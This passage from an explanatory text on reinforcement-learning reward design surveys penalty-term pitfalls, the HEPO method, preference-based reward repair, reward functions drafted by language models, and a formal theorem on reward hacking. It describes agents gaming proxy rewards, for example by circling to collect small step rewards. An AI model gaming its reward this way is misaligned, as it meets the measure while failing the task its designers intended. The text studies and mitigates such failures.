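*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* examines the problem term by term. If the task reward is $r^+$ and the penalty is $\lambda\psi$, the robot receives

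$$(1-\delta)(r^+ - \lambda\psi).$$

Violations therefore reduce penalties, and they tend to occur when penalties are large, since a robot that exceeds its torque limit is probably also using a lot of power. At a hard limit, where $\delta = 1$, the power penalty for that step is zero.

The proposed remedy is to make every term non-negative. Instead of a penalty on $\psi$, the robot receives a reward of $\exp(-\psi/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a constant the designer chooses. This term falls from 1 when $\psi$ is zero to 0.37 when $\psi = \mu$ and 0.05 when $\psi = 3\mu$, so breaking a limit can only reduce the reward.

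The remedy has costs of its own, because

$$\exp(-\psi/\mu) = 1 - \big(1 - \exp(-\psi/\mu)\big).$$

The new term equals a survival bonus of 1 minus a penalty between 0 and 1. Like any survival bonus, it can make standing still more attractive, and the penalty is nearly the same for high and very high power. Saving power also adds only half as much reward while $\delta = 0.5$, so using extra power still loses less reward during a violation.

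The lunar study trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach target positions in one-sixth of Earth's gravity. In 5,000 test episodes on easy terrain, it never broke a hard limit. These are the shares of time it spent beyond three of its soft limits, compared with a robot trained without any soft limits:

| Limit | With soft limits | Without soft limits |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.9% |
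| Joints far from their normal positions | 6.5% | 38.6% |
| Body speed above 0.25 m/s | 11.6% | 22.7% |

The speed limit conflicts with the task. An episode lasts 10 seconds and the furthest targets are 2.5 metres away, so the robot can reach them in time only by moving at the 0.25 m/s limit throughout. The experiments vary the limits but not the form of the reward, so they show that the limits work but not whether non-negative terms work better than penalties.

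### Protecting the task reward from the hints

Designers can also keep their hints and stop them from displacing the task. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, propose a method called HEPO for this. It separates the task reward, such as distance travelled, from a heuristic reward made up of the designer's hints. It then trains two policies side by side. One maximises only the heuristic return $H$, and the other solves

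$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H),$$

where $J$ is the task return and $\pi_H$ is the policy trained on hints alone. In practice, the main policy's reward on each step is $(1+\alpha)$ times the task reward plus the heuristic reward. If the main policy falls behind the other on the task, the algorithm raises $\alpha$, and if it gets ahead, the algorithm lowers it. The designer doesn't have to set the balance by hand.

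Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated tasks, including locomotion and two-handed manipulation. They scaled the task returns so that random behaviour scored 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone scored about 1. Averaged over the middle half of runs, HEPO scored 1.13. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight gave 0.84, and the task reward alone gave 0.17. Potential-based shaping, with the heuristic reward as the potential, scored 0.02. This shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but that helps little if the agent never learns a policy close to the best one.

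In another experiment, 12 graduate students wrote heuristic rewards for a robot arm opening a cabinet. HEPO did better than ordinary PPO with 9 of the 12 rewards, and its score across all of them was 0.94, compared with 0.44 for PPO. One student gave the action penalty a weight of 1, while the benchmark's own reward uses 7.5. With the student's reward, PPO scored 0.30 and HEPO scored 1.68.

HEPO didn't help with two rewards whose distance term had the wrong sign, so that the arm was rewarded for moving away from the cabinet. Both methods scored zero. A policy trained on either reward never opens the cabinet, so the constraint only requires the main policy to do at least as well as one that always fails.

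HEPO uses no more simulated experience than PPO, because each of its two policies collects half of it, but it has to update two networks. It is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. It also relies on a sound task reward. If the task reward were progress with a floor at zero, HEPO would preserve the incentive to circle.

### Correcting a reward from comparisons

If the task reward itself is wrong, people can help to correct it by comparing examples of behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their method Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction:

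$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s').$$

Each round begins by training an agent on the current reward. People then compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A neural network learns the correction $g$ from these comparisons, and the next round trains a new agent on the corrected reward.

The comparisons alone don't determine the correction $g$. In the earlier motorway example, mean speed gave blocking the ramp a higher score than merging. If people prefer merging, $g$ could lower the score for blocking or raise the score for merging. The method favours lowering the score for blocking, on the assumption that reward hacking usually comes from behaviour the designer scored too highly. To do this, it penalises corrections to the preferred trajectory of any pair that the original reward ranked wrongly. If the original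 reward ranked the pair correctly, it penalises corrections to both. These penalties fade over the rounds, so the method can still raise scores that were too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on traffic, COVID-19 policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world. With three training runs per method, it matched or beat every alternative by the end in all four tasks. Its advantage was weakest in traffic, where a standard method that learns a whole reward from preferences did about as well. Without the penalties on unnecessary corrections, performance was lower and less stable. Even a randomly initialised reference policy gave competitive results.

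A computer generated all the comparisons from the true reward, with occasional random errors. Real people would have to judge whole episodes, which in the traffic task last 300 steps and involve many cars. The designer also has to retrain the agent after every round.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can quickly draft reward functions as code. Wang and colleagues studied what goes wrong with these drafts. In their experiments, a language model wrote a reward function from a task description, and PPO then trained an agent with it. Most tasks were grid worlds in which the agent must, for example, fetch a key and unlock a door.

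Two kinds of failure kept recurring. The first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, is a stream of small rewards that outweighs the task. One function gave 0.02 for every step forwards, so 300 steps would earn 6, while finishing the task earned at most 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes. The second was misunderstanding the simulator, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Rewards too small to guide the agent were rarer.

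To repair these faults, the researchers trained each agent briefly, then gave the language model the results, a diagnosis and a list of common mistakes, and asked it for a new version. They allowed up to three rounds. The table shows average success over ten runs on two tasks, DoorKey and KeyCorridor. The third and fourth rows come from control experiments that removed parts of the feedback.

| Reward | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
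|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 2% | 12% |
| First draft by the language model | 58% | 31% |
| Revised from the results alone | 69% | 12% |
| Revised from the results and the list of mistakes | 88% | 71% |
| Revised with the diagnosis as well | 98% | 87% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29% |

The list of common mistakes seems to account for much of the improvement. The further gain from the diagnosis could be due to chance, because results varied widely between runs.

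In a stricter test, the language model received the list and a full description of the simulator before writing its first draft. The first drafts had no detectable coding errors, which left less to fix through feedback. Across three models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first and revised drafts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest difference was with Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 84% to nearly 100%. Success fell from 52% to 47% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

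For locomotion, feedback made little difference or did harm. The false alarms described earlier led the language model to remove useful terms from its rewards. Replacing the alarm with a check on whether returns were rising or falling stopped this, but performance did not clearly improve. On Hopper, training longer with the simulator's ordinary reward worked better than revising rewards. It gave a return of 882 when the agent trained for as many episodes as the whole revision process used, while the revised rewards gave 472.

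### What tests cannot rule out

Suppose a reward passes every script and its logs look healthy. It could still have a flaw that no one has found. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove that this is almost unavoidable. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfies

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

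An agent that switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ earns more proxy reward while doing worse at the real task.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and all policies that choose actions based only on the current state, possibly at random. Over these policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable if and only if both rank all policies identically or at least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A useful proxy that only simplifies the true reward is therefore always hackable.

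When outcomes are uncertain, a proxy can favor the wrong action even if it ranks the outcomes correctly. Suppose a car's true reward is −50 for crashing, 0 for parking and 10 for arriving, and the proxy is the same except that a crash earns only −5. Arriving is best and crashing is worst under both. But driving beats parking under the true reward only if the car arrives on more than 83% of its trips, while under the proxy it needs to arrive on only about 33%. A car that arrives on 70% of its trips averages 5.5 per trip under the proxy and −8 under the true reward. The two rewards would favor the same choice at every level of risk only if they had the same break-even arrival rate.

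Indicator terms can cause the same problem. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a smooth reward and a step function that looks like a simpler version of it. Suppose three positions have true rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and an indicator gives them 0, 1 and 1. Under the true reward, an even chance of ending up at either end is better than staying in the middle, with an expected reward of 0.6 rather than 0.5. The indicator reverses this ranking, because staying gives 1 and the gamble gives an expected 0.5.

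The general proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

An agent can shift these visit counts $F^\pi$ a little in any direction the environment allows by slightly changing its action probabilities. If two non-trivial rewards rank policies differently, some small shift raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The result therefore still holds if the designer considers only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

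For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, however, some non-trivial proxies are unhackable even though they rank the policies differently from the true reward. Eight scripts are such a set, so a reward can pass a test on all eight and still be unsafe for the policies that training might find.

The theorem does not establish how likely an agent is to find the harmful pair, or how much worse the true return would be. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that an agent would almost never discover. Laidlaw and colleagues consider it clearly too restrictive and propose the definition given earlier instead.

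Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means restricting the policies an agent can adopt or limiting how hard training optimises the proxy. The penalty for departing from human-like driving, described earlier, is one way to do this.
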